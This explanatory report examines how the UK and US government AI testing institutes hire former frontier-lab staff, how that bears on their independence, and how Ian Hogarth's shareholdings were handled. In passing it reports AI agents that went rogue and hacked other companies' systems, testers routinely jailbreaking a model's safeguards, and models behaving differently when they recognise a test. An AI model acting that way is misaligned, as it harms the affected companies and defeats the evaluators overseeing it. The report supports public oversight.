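# Hiring from AI companies to staff government AI institutes, and what it does to their independence

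## Why governments hire from the companies they check

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangers to the public. These models are built by a few companies, called frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Both bodies have hired former employees of these companies because much of the skill of testing such models developed there. As with older kinds of oversight, this raises the question of whether these officials can judge their former employers on the evidence.

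The UK's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces its work to a meeting in May 2023, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to voluntarily let his government test new models before release. The institute's staff check whether a model could help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The institute also lists research on whether systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. It cannot block a release, and UK Parliament published a description of it as "not a regulator itself".

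The Commerce Department set up the US body in the same months, as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, when "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, was added to the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, responsible for testing models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has no regulatory powers either. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024)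 treats that lack as a defining trait of the early institutes.

Such bodies might examine loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. In a small-scale example from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on their own, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. People noticed those intrusions and could act on them. A more serious case would be a system whose operators notice the problem too late or cannot shut it down.

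### A choice with a cost either way

The British government's November 2023 announcement of its institute, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised action so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety. That required people outside the companies who could test the models. TIME reported that until that year, such testing had been possible only inside the companies. In January 2025, the close study of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, was still a young science practised mostly in private at the big developers. A ministry that recruited only career civil servants would have depended on the companies to explain what a test result meant and, more awkwardly, to advise on which tests were worth running.

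An institute with no officials who have worked at a frontier AI developer must rely on what the companies tell it. Hiring such people lets it check the companies' claims, but it may then share the assumptions behind them.

Governments can also hire able people from universities, nonprofit research groups and intelligence agencies, and the UK institute draws on all of them. By its own account, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI. Colleagues from other backgrounds can question what a former lab researcher takes for granted. But the companies influence outside testers too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between independent evaluators and the firms they assess. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent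 AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. An institute that hired only from nonprofit evaluators could therefore become dependent on the companies in a different way.

### Five things independence can mean

The official view of a risk is what a public body states or publishes in its own name, whatever its staff say in private. That view can be independent in at least five senses, and an institute may meet one but not another.

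The plainest form of independence is freedom from financial interest. A former employee may still hold shares in a developer, and a finding that delays a launch can lower their value. Without meaning to be dishonest, such an official might ask for one more round of tests before publishing bad news about the old firm, or examine its rivals more closely. Governments can require officials to sell or give up their holdings (divestment) or to stay out of decisions in which they have an interest (recusal). Both can leave records that outsiders could check if the government releases them.

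An official with no financial stake in an AI company may still hope to work for one later. Developers pay far more than ministries, few other employers want quite this expertise, and some recruits join government only for a "tour of duty", a short period before they return to industry. That gives such an official a reason to keep the tone of a report mild. The hope of a job could also make testers more thorough, since finding a flaw that a company's own staff missed shows the company how skilled they are. Researchers have tried to measure which effect is stronger among other kinds of regulators.

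If a developer gives an institute access voluntarily and can withhold its next model, the institute risks losing access when it criticizes the present one. Managers might soften the wording, leave a result unpublished or give the company longer to respond. The institute would face the same pressure even if none of its staff had worked at an AI company.

The beliefs that researchers bring from their old employer are harder to see, and rules on shareholdings don't address them. A researcher who spends years at a developer learns which dangers serious people worry about, what counts as good evidence and which remedies are realistic. These beliefs may well be correct, but if they are wrong, staff will probably fail to ask some questions they should. For example, a team trained to measure how well a model can hack may never ask whether the company's launch schedule leaves time to act on the results.

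Political direction comes from the government itself. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently become involved and that officials at the US centre had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics told the news agency that the administration might tone down findings in deference to industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. British ministers also have reason to be tactful with AI companies, whose heads, according to TIME, can expand or withdraw an industry that the government hopes will bring growth.

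This last kind of dependence makes the others harder to detect. If an institute issues a mild statement about loss of control, the cause may be its lab-trained staff, a manager anxious about access, or a minister's office, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone. Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can work through money, career hopes, dependence or shared beliefs. Political direction can reinforce any of these influences or counteract them.

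### Two opposite charges

On the matter of beliefs, lab-trained staff are open to two charges that point in opposite directions.

One objection to hiring from AI companies is that the recruits bring an exaggerated fear of catastrophe. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about private evaluators in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They argue that American plans for licensed testing view safety through a "catastrophic-risk lens" and neglect everyday harms, such as those that may arise when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. They also warn of "industry and ideological capture". Araujo and colleagues had already collected related objections to the government institutes, some from researchers who thought that safety tests cover bias and fairness badly, others from American groups who worried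 about innovation. President Trump has gone further and dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". If this objection is right, an institute full of former lab researchers will rate the risk of losing control of AI higher than its evidence supports, and will spend too much of its testers' time on it.

The other charge is that people who have spent their careers at developers may accept that companies will keep building ever stronger models, and so think the only sensible job for a government is to test each one and suggest safeguards. Critics can cite Kalkar and colleagues here too, who write that evaluation on the companies' terms reinforces a narrow purpose centred on the developer. TIME summed up the harshest view of the UK institute as "a taxpayer-funded helper" to rich companies that release potentially dangerous systems on their own authority. The institute says that its privileged access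 lets it support the companies' safety decisions, but a critic would point out that the companies still make those decisions. If this charge is right, official reports will describe the danger adequately but recommend nothing that would slow the companies down.

A person can be alarmed by AI and still accept it, because beliefs about how large the danger is are separate from beliefs about what anyone can do about it. The heads of the AI companies have done both. They kept building AI after signing a declaration that ranked its risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They had signed it by the time of the Downing Street meeting, and Sunak wanted to know why.

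Their signatures also show why agreement with a company is poor evidence of capture. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned of "loss of control" and called for a slower pace of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, while Trump dismissed the concern. An institute that warned of loss of control that month would have agreed with three company heads, while one that played down the risk would have agreed with the president and any company that wanted to launch quickly. Officials and executives may agree because one group has captured the other, or because both have read the same test results. A company can also have commercial reasons to warn about its model, since the warning advertises how powerful the model is. Capture is easier to detect when the evidence conflicts with the company's interest.

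Lab-trained officials are also not representative of the firms they left. They gave up a great deal of pay, and according to TIME, part of what the UK institute offered in return was a place to work on safety away from industry's conflicts of interest. Researchers who were content with how their company handled risk had less reason to leave. An official from OpenAI may therefore be more worried about risk than the average colleague who stayed, and may have moved because of that worry rather than acquired it at OpenAI. Selection could also work in the companies' favour, because an institute that depends on their goodwill might prefer candidates they trust. With so few people involved, and little public record of what each believed before joining a company, it is very hard to separate the effect of lab training from the effect of who chose to leave and whom the government hired.

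### Signs of an independent view

Outsiders cannot inspect motives, but they can compare what an institute does with what a company would have liked it to do.

The easiest sign of independence to observe is a published finding that a company would not welcome. When the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude, they found that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording requests to defeat them. They published this while both institutes had senior lab-trained staff. This is some evidence of independence, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had tried to prevent the test instead of giving access voluntarily. A lack of published findings is much harder to interpret. In January 2025 TIME reported that the UK institute often kept its results private, citing security and intellectual property, and outsiders cannot tell whether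 an institute has suppressed a finding or had none to publish.

A second sign of independence would be an institute studying risks outside the companies' own categories. Developers pay particular attention to a few domains, including hacking and biology, when they decide which safeguards a model needs. The US centre has a similar stated focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK institute covers these too, but also lists how AI might sway people's views and how society could withstand its spread. Staff who had simply adopted the companies' categories would have had less reason to add such topics. Overlap is weak evidence of company influence, because any government would want to know whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent.

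An institute would show its independence most clearly by recommending something the companies oppose, but one without regulatory duties will seldom do so. This test requires knowing what the companies wanted at the time. A request for a bigger budget for the US centre would not count, because OpenAI has made the same request, as the Associated Press reported. A call for compulsory access to models, or for a halt to a particular release, would count if the developers opposed it. Even then, staff from the intelligence services might be responsible for it, rather than anyone from a lab.

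### Does a lack of power protect an institute?

Araujo and colleagues discussed the danger of capture in an October 2024 policy brief, which described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". They thought that being part of government had probably made these institutes less prone to capture than an industry-run scheme would be. But they reported the worry that closeness to the companies could distort oversight, especially where it relied on voluntary commitments the companies had devised themselves, and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement might reduce support for real regulation.

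They replied that institutes should be transparent and stick to research, standards and cooperation. An institute can work with companies more easily if other agencies regulate them, and it can advise those agencies on what it learns. The brief also gives the counterargument that an agency with both expertise and regulatory power might write technically sounder rules.

The reply is reasonable, since a company gains most from influence over an official who can block its product, and an institute that can block nothing has less to offer. But an institute without that power also has more reason to please the companies, as happened in Britain. During the access talks of 2023, the government asked for the weights of the companies' models, which the companies regarded as out of the question. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, dropped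 the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. According to TIME, they also concluded that it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing the access on which the institute's work relied. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and himself a former lab researcher, told the magazine that such a relationship was "hard to avoid" in a "purely voluntary regime".

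The institute did win some concessions in those talks. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them, and the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. Araujo and colleagues suggest that governments have this bargaining power because companies that refuse a request risk tougher measures later. That power lasts only as long as the threat is believable. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but had brought none to Parliament by January 2025. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in early August 2026 but did not publish its text, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The accord that Trump and the companies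 unveiled that September signalled no regulation for now, NPR reported.

Transparency, the other half of the reply, has also fallen short. The UK institute publishes selectively, and by late 2026 the US centre was not publishing its research at all.

An institute may also gain formal powers. The UK institute has worked on capability thresholds, levels of ability in a model that could trigger stricter government rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House panel had approved a bill to put the US centre into law. A separate draft from the same month would have had the centre license the private bodies that assess frontier models. The more such findings and licences decide, the more a company gains by influencing them, and officials would still need its permission to see the models. A legal right of access would reduce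 that dependence on permission, but it wouldn't change the beliefs that former lab researchers bring from their old employers, whether they join an advisory institute or a regulator.

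## Ian Hogarth: an AI investor as chair of the UK institute

When Ian Hogarth joined the UK institute, he was an investor in a frontier AI developer but had not worked for one. His case shows how the British government handles a financial interest, which rules can remove more easily than other kinds of dependence.

Hogarth studied artificial intelligence at Cambridge and co-founded Songkick, a concert discovery service, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce*. He later co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. From 2018 he co-wrote the State of AI report, an annual review of the field. He invested early in Anthropic but publicly criticised how fast companies were developing advanced AI, as Tech Monitor noted when he was appointed.

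In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the UK institute was then called. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT. The taskforce had an initial £100 million, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The announcement presented Hogarth's "connections across the AI sector" as a qualification. Those connections were also a problem, because the taskforce would examine models from Anthropic, which Hogarth partly owned.

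### What the agreement required

The notice disclosed that Hogarth would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The public learned little more for the next sixteen months. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords committee on communications and digital matters, asked for details. Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, replied on 19 October, and UK Parliament published her reply. Munby had gone through Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings and signed a joint statement with him on what to do about each. She would not release the statement, calling it commercially sensitive. She also wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" the measures, so part of the work was unfinished four months into his job and two weeks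 before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

On 18 October 2024, DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a summary of the agreement. It sets out what Hogarth could own, which decisions he had to avoid and what he had to keep confidential.

Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. DSIT judged that this rule covered four of his holdings: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London start-up that works on keeping AI under human control; Lakera, a Swiss firm that sells protection against attacks on language models; and Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, although DSIT did not consider it covered by the rule.

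Unusually, DSIT and Hogarth priced these sales at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day he sold. If a holding was worth $100,000 that June and $150,000 at the time of sale, Hogarth would receive $100,000 and the other $50,000 would go to the buyer. He therefore had nothing to gain from waiting for good news about a company before selling, or from anything he did in office, including overseeing staff who might produce a favourable test result. But DSIT did not name the buyers or give the dates of sale, so outsiders cannot check who received any later gain.

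Stability AI was the exception, and DSIT wrote only that Hogarth "has made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from that shareholding. It did not say what the arrangements were or why he had not sold the shares, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Promising any proceeds to charity, for example, would stop him from profiting if the company did well, but he would still own shares in a company that his institute might need to examine.

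The recusal rule required Hogarth to stay out of procurement decisions where he had a financial interest in the company concerned. In the published summary, the rule does not extend to choosing which models to test or which results to publish. This hardly mattered for Anthropic once he no longer held shares in it. But for Stability AI and the companies that DSIT had judged out of scope, the rule did not cover most of the institute's work.

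Hogarth also agreed not to share non-public information from the institute with his outside interests. If a venture investor knew that an unreleased model could already do the work a start-up planned to sell, he could avoid investing in the start-up before other investors knew the reason. This requirement is the hardest to check, because outsiders would have to know both what Hogarth had learned and why Plural had made each investment.

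Hogarth kept his job at Plural throughout, but he had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell Plural's stakes, or any direct interest of his own, in companies directly within the institute's scope. The rule made an exception where he was only a "minority passive investor" in a collective fund, presumably because such an investor doesn't choose what the fund buys. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the commitment for his last listed term as ten days a year, and the institute could hardly have asked him to give up his career for that. A chair with so little time must leave most choices about testing to full-time leaders such as Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist.

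### What the Anthropic shares would have been worth

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Neither Hogarth nor DSIT has published the size of his stake, but that 225-fold rise would turn $100,000 of shares held throughout into as much as $22.5 million.

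The true figure would be lower, because a growing company issues new shares, which makes each old share a smaller part of the company. If new issues had halved an early investor's fraction, the $100,000 would have become $11.25 million. Hogarth also sold at the June price, so he would have received any gain in Anthropic's value since January and given up less by selling. He told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". He called it an "expensive" choice but the right one.

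The sum Hogarth gave up is weak evidence of his independence, since nobody in June 2023 could have known how large it would become. It is better evidence of the conflict of interest that the rule prevented. A chair who still held $22.5 million of Anthropic shares in the spring of 2026 would have lost $2.25 million if the company's value fell by a tenth. That April his institute tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, and released its findings six days after the company announced the model. In February 2025 the government had also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, which DSIT announced on the day it renamed the institute. If Hogarth had kept the shares, critics could reasonably have questioned both the test results and the government's closeness to the company.

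### What selling the shares left in place

An early investor usually knows a company's founders, has argued that it deserves money and may still want it to succeed. Selling the shares doesn't change this. Hogarth may also have kept the beliefs that led him to invest, including a view of which developer takes safety most seriously. But he was also warning that AI, which he had profited from, was being developed too fast, so his public position would have been hard to predict from his investments alone.

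DSIT named only some of Hogarth's other investments. Tech Monitor reported that, by his own count, he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, while ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* put the number at over 40. DSIT found four conflicts, and Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty. On the higher count, that leaves more than 45 AI investments that he had already disposed of or that officials judged to be outside the institute's scope. The public summary mentions "a number of financial interests" that were judged out of scope, but does not name them or set out any restrictions on them.

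DSIT listed the companies where he was a director, and some of them depend on the AI industry. Oriole Networks develops optical connections for AI data centres, and Unitary has sold AI that moderates online content. Neither builds the kind of model that the institute tests, so DSIT had a defensible reason to leave them alone. But Oriole could sell more equipment if AI developers expand quickly, and its business would probably suffer if a government slowed them down. The agreement dealt with companies that the institute might examine or buy from, but did little about a general financial interest in the growth of AI. Almost any technology investor has that interest, and a government could avoid it only by appointing someone else.

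Officials had promised "regular checks and controls" as the taskforce's work developed. The work did change, but the published summary does not show whether those checks ever added a company to the list of four.

### The Citizens investigation

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the journalism non-profit The Citizens accused the taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published a version of its findings as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The investigation was about four other people and mentioned Hogarth only in passing. Yet his shareholdings were the clearest financial conflict on the taskforce, and Munby's letter shows that officials had not finished dealing with them.

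Part of the charge was about effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Some take well-paid jobs so they can give more away, which they call "earning to give". Others put preventing human extinction first, including extinction caused by AI, because so many lives would be at stake. The movement's reputation suffered when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and prosecutors accused its founder, the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Citizens argued that the movement and the large technology companies had together shifted the government's attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms and disinformation, to a "far-off apocalypse". It also argued that the companies benefit from talk of doom because it distracts from their own conduct and helps them shut out competitors.

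The investigation documented several connections. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit and was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in it in 2017 and 2022. Mila, the Canadian research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, most of it from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

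These connections could affect someone's judgement in different ways. Clifford's company had taken money from people whose firm the taskforce would examine, which is a clear reason to ask about recusal. A grant from Open Philanthropy gives a researcher no share in any developer's profits. Krueger's grants may show what he believes, but they don't show that money produced his views, because a funder worried about catastrophe will tend to choose researchers who already share the worry. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally" received the money, while The Citizens listed the grants without establishing how much was income and how much paid for research.

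The Citizens went furthest beyond its evidence when it suggested that these connections had effects. It asked, for example, whether Bengio's ties to a software company with government customers had "any role to play", but offered no evidence that they had. It also didn't identify any test that someone had softened or any contract that someone had steered. Its strongest example was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had co-founded. The government chose it as a partner for its summit research while he was on the taskforce. This was a potential conflict of interest, but the investigation did not establish whether he took part in the decision.

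DSIT did not respond to Byline Times' request for comment or say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The nearest thing to an official reply is Munby's letter of the same month, in which she wrote that all appointments followed the department's normal conflict policy but described measures only for Hogarth. Tech Monitor had reported in June that similar divestment rules would apply to other members as they joined, so Byline Times had good reason to ask, "What about the rest of the group?" By February 2025 the department had also published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, which answered part of the question more than a year after it was asked.

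### His status since December 2025

DSIT recorded Hogarth's last term as ending on 9 December 2025. Nine days later, Murray listed Hogarth's chairmanship among "appointments that have now ended". But The New York Times, which had interviewed Hogarth, called him "now chair of the institute" in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute's website still named him as chair in June.

The government may have renewed his appointment without a public notice. In *Ministers*, another written answer to Parliament, Thomas-Symonds (2026) said that departments must announce such appointments, generally when they make them, but no announcement for Hogarth has been found. He may have carried on informally, or the institute may have left an old title on its website. The newspaper's interview makes an outdated title less likely but does not rule it out. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed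 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new vice-chair and did not name a chair.

Hogarth was therefore probably still acting as chair in mid-2026, but his formal appointment had ended according to government records, and his position since then is unconfirmed. This affects his conflict agreement, because DSIT described his restrictions at Plural as applying "during his appointment as chair". UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the government had scrapped DSIT by August 2026. If Hogarth is still chair, the public does not know which of those restrictions still apply to him.

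## Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers at the UK institute

Hogarth worked for the UK institute only part-time. Until autumn 2026, its full-time technical leaders included former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, while all of its directors came from government.

### Who led the science and who ran the institute

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, previously worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he co-led a project on neural networks that prove mathematical theorems. He then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and started work the following April.

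Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. Although her new title was technical, her jobs at OpenAI from 2021 were in governance and policy, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She therefore probably knew more about how a developer makes decisions than about how it builds a model.

Chris Summerfield was a research director. The AI Security Institute wrote in June 2026 that he and Irving had "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Irving's career covers both companies and Summerfield's covers Oxford, so the statement doesn't establish whether Summerfield also led a team at DeepMind.

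Some technical leaders came to the institute by other routes. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses. Yarin Gal, a professor, was one of three research directors in March 2025, along with Irving and Summerfield, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team*.

Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was the founding director. In 2025 he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont took over as the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete replaced him.

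De Zoete had helped create the institute. He was Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the British preparations for the Bletchley summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, describes him as a former special adviser to the then education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Silicon Valley accelerator Y Combinator in 2018.

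Under this arrangement, people trained at the companies had the most influence over which tests the institute ran and how it interpreted the results. The directors answered to ministers and were responsible for the whole institute, including what it published, so if it understated a risk, officials who had never worked for an AI company could be responsible. But a director who doubts a chief scientist's interpretation of a test needs either technical knowledge or other scientists to consult. Beaumont was better placed than most officials because he had led an AI research lab within government. Outsiders cannot see how often directors overruled scientists or deferred to them.

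The division was never complete, because a career official, Nate Burnikell, also managed much of the research. He had worked on the government's COVID-19 response and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes. He became head of safety at the 2023 taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. In August 2026 he became chief strategy officer.

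By late 2026, officials had become more prominent in the AI Security Institute's leadership. In October the institute was inviting interest in a research director post, and in November its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed Irving and Gal as former leaders. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that the institute published at the end of November. Leung still held a senior position, but it was no longer full-time.

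### Leung's work in Downing Street

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser. According to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. The government wanted her to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects, and it linked the job to its plans for economic growth.

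For the next thirteen months, Leung both helped to lead the testing of the companies' models and advised the prime minister on getting the most out of their industry. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. That policy depends on technology companies choosing to invest in Britain, so Leung had a reason to stay on good terms with them that was unrelated to her years at OpenAI. Any official with both jobs would have had the same reason. The arrangement also benefited the institute, because she could take a worrying test result straight to the prime minister.

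On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a newer government group with a name similar to the institute's original one. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint another AI adviser to the prime minister. If that person takes over the work on growth, Leung's security advice will be easier to separate from the government's wish for investment. The announcement does not specify her hours or a vice-chair's authority over testing.

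### Staff, money and pay

The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". A month later, the institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff, plus separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. If the website is right, the whole institute employs well over 100 people, and the newspaper probably counted only the technical staff or rounded heavily. The counts may also differ in whether they include temporary staff, since some people at the institute are on loan from other employers or on consulting contracts.

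It is unclear how many of these people came from frontier AI developers. The institute says that its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs" but gives no breakdown by employer. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places they came from, also without numbers. Because the public evidence is about a few leaders, it is hard to judge from the staff as a whole whether the institute is an outpost of the companies.

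The institute's budget is £66 million a year. Mint also reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which is probably meant to last several years, since it would pay for more than three and a half at that rate. Adding the £100 million that the taskforce received at the start brings the total to £340 million, close to the £360 million in total government backing that The New York Times reports. The US centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British budget is almost nine times as large at the newspaper's exchange rate.

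AI companies also fund a little of the institute's work. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a grant scheme the institute runs for outside researchers, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was about a fifth of the £27 million then available to some 60 projects. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also contributed. OpenAI's pledge gives the institute's managers one more thing they could lose by falling out with the company, though none of this money pays the salaries of the people who test OpenAI's models, and the pledge equals less than a tenth of the institute's yearly budget.

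Staff at the AI Security Institute, except senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year. *Expression of Interest*, the institute's August 2026 advert, breaks this maximum into a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 for researchers at the top level. The lowest technical level pays £65,000 to £75,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 at the top level.

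AI companies pay far more. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down or left "multimillion-dollar pay packages". The institute's pay ceiling of £145,000 is about $195,000 by the newspaper's conversion, so a $2 million package would be worth about ten times as much. This comparison is rough because the newspaper does not name the people or say how much of their pay was in shares, which can lose value.

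Higher pay at AI companies makes returning to one attractive, and some institute contracts are short. In a 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute offered £105,000 to £135,000 for a post lasting 12 to 24 months, available as a temporary job, a loan or a secondment. Someone on a one-year contract has to think about their next employer within months of arriving. The advert does not specify which organisations could lend staff, or whether they included AI companies.

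### Company shares held by ordinary staff

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, and researchers who move into government may still own those shares. Suppose a tester at the top of the pay scale kept $1 million of shares in a former employer. If a damaging test result cut the company's value by a tenth, the tester would lose $100,000, about half a year's pay.

Conflict-of-interest rules are clearer for the institute's chair than for its researchers. Board members of public bodies have their own code of conduct, under which DSIT required Hogarth, as chair, to declare any private interests, including those of close family, that might conflict with his duties. Ordinary researchers are employees, and the institute's August 2026 job advert refers them to the Civil Service Code, which sets general standards of behaviour. The advert also describes criminal record and security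 checks but doesn't mention shares in AI companies.

Researchers may still have to declare or sell their shares under wider civil service rules, and DSIT's most senior official wrote in 2023 that all appointments to the taskforce followed the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. But the institute's recruitment material does not explain how that policy applies to someone who arrives from OpenAI with OpenAI shares, and the announcement of Leung's new roles did not mention whether she had ever held any. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the institute treats its testers as strictly as the government treated Hogarth.

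Recusal would also work less well for testers than for a chair. Hogarth could leave a purchasing decision to someone else with little effect on the institute. If a former OpenAI researcher stayed out of every test of an OpenAI model, the institute would lose the knowledge it had hired them for. Moving them to tests of Anthropic's models would not solve the problem, because an owner of OpenAI shares can gain when a rival's launch goes badly. Selling the shares removes the incentives to favour OpenAI and to judge its rivals harshly, and a strict institute could keep a new recruit away from tests of any leading model until the sale was complete.

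### What lab experience adds to a test

The benefit of hiring from AI companies is easiest to see in a single test, such as one the institute might run to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The institute's staff must first choose tasks for the model. They cannot ask it to design a real weapon with classified details, because it runs on the company's computers. Irving told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gives detailed advice on a difficult experiment with that virus can do the same with a dangerous one. This works only if the harmless task requires the same skills. If the experiment is famous, the model may have memorised the instructions from its training text, and a high score would reflect recall rather than an ability to plan new work. A biologist can judge whether the two experiments are equally difficult,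 but someone who has trained models is more likely to suspect memorisation.

A model may score badly because it lacks the skill, but also because the testers worded the question poorly or gave it too few tools, or because its safeguards made it refuse. The institute also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Former company researchers have experience of improving a disappointing model's performance, and the institute has recruited for that skill. In its *Research Scientist* advert, it sought people who had improved AI agents or fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on selected examples). If a few days of such work raise a model's score sharply, the first score reflected the way the model was tested more than its ability.

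The number of attempts also matters. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail. A tester who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A criminal can keep trying too, so a report of only one attempt could make the model look much safer than it is.

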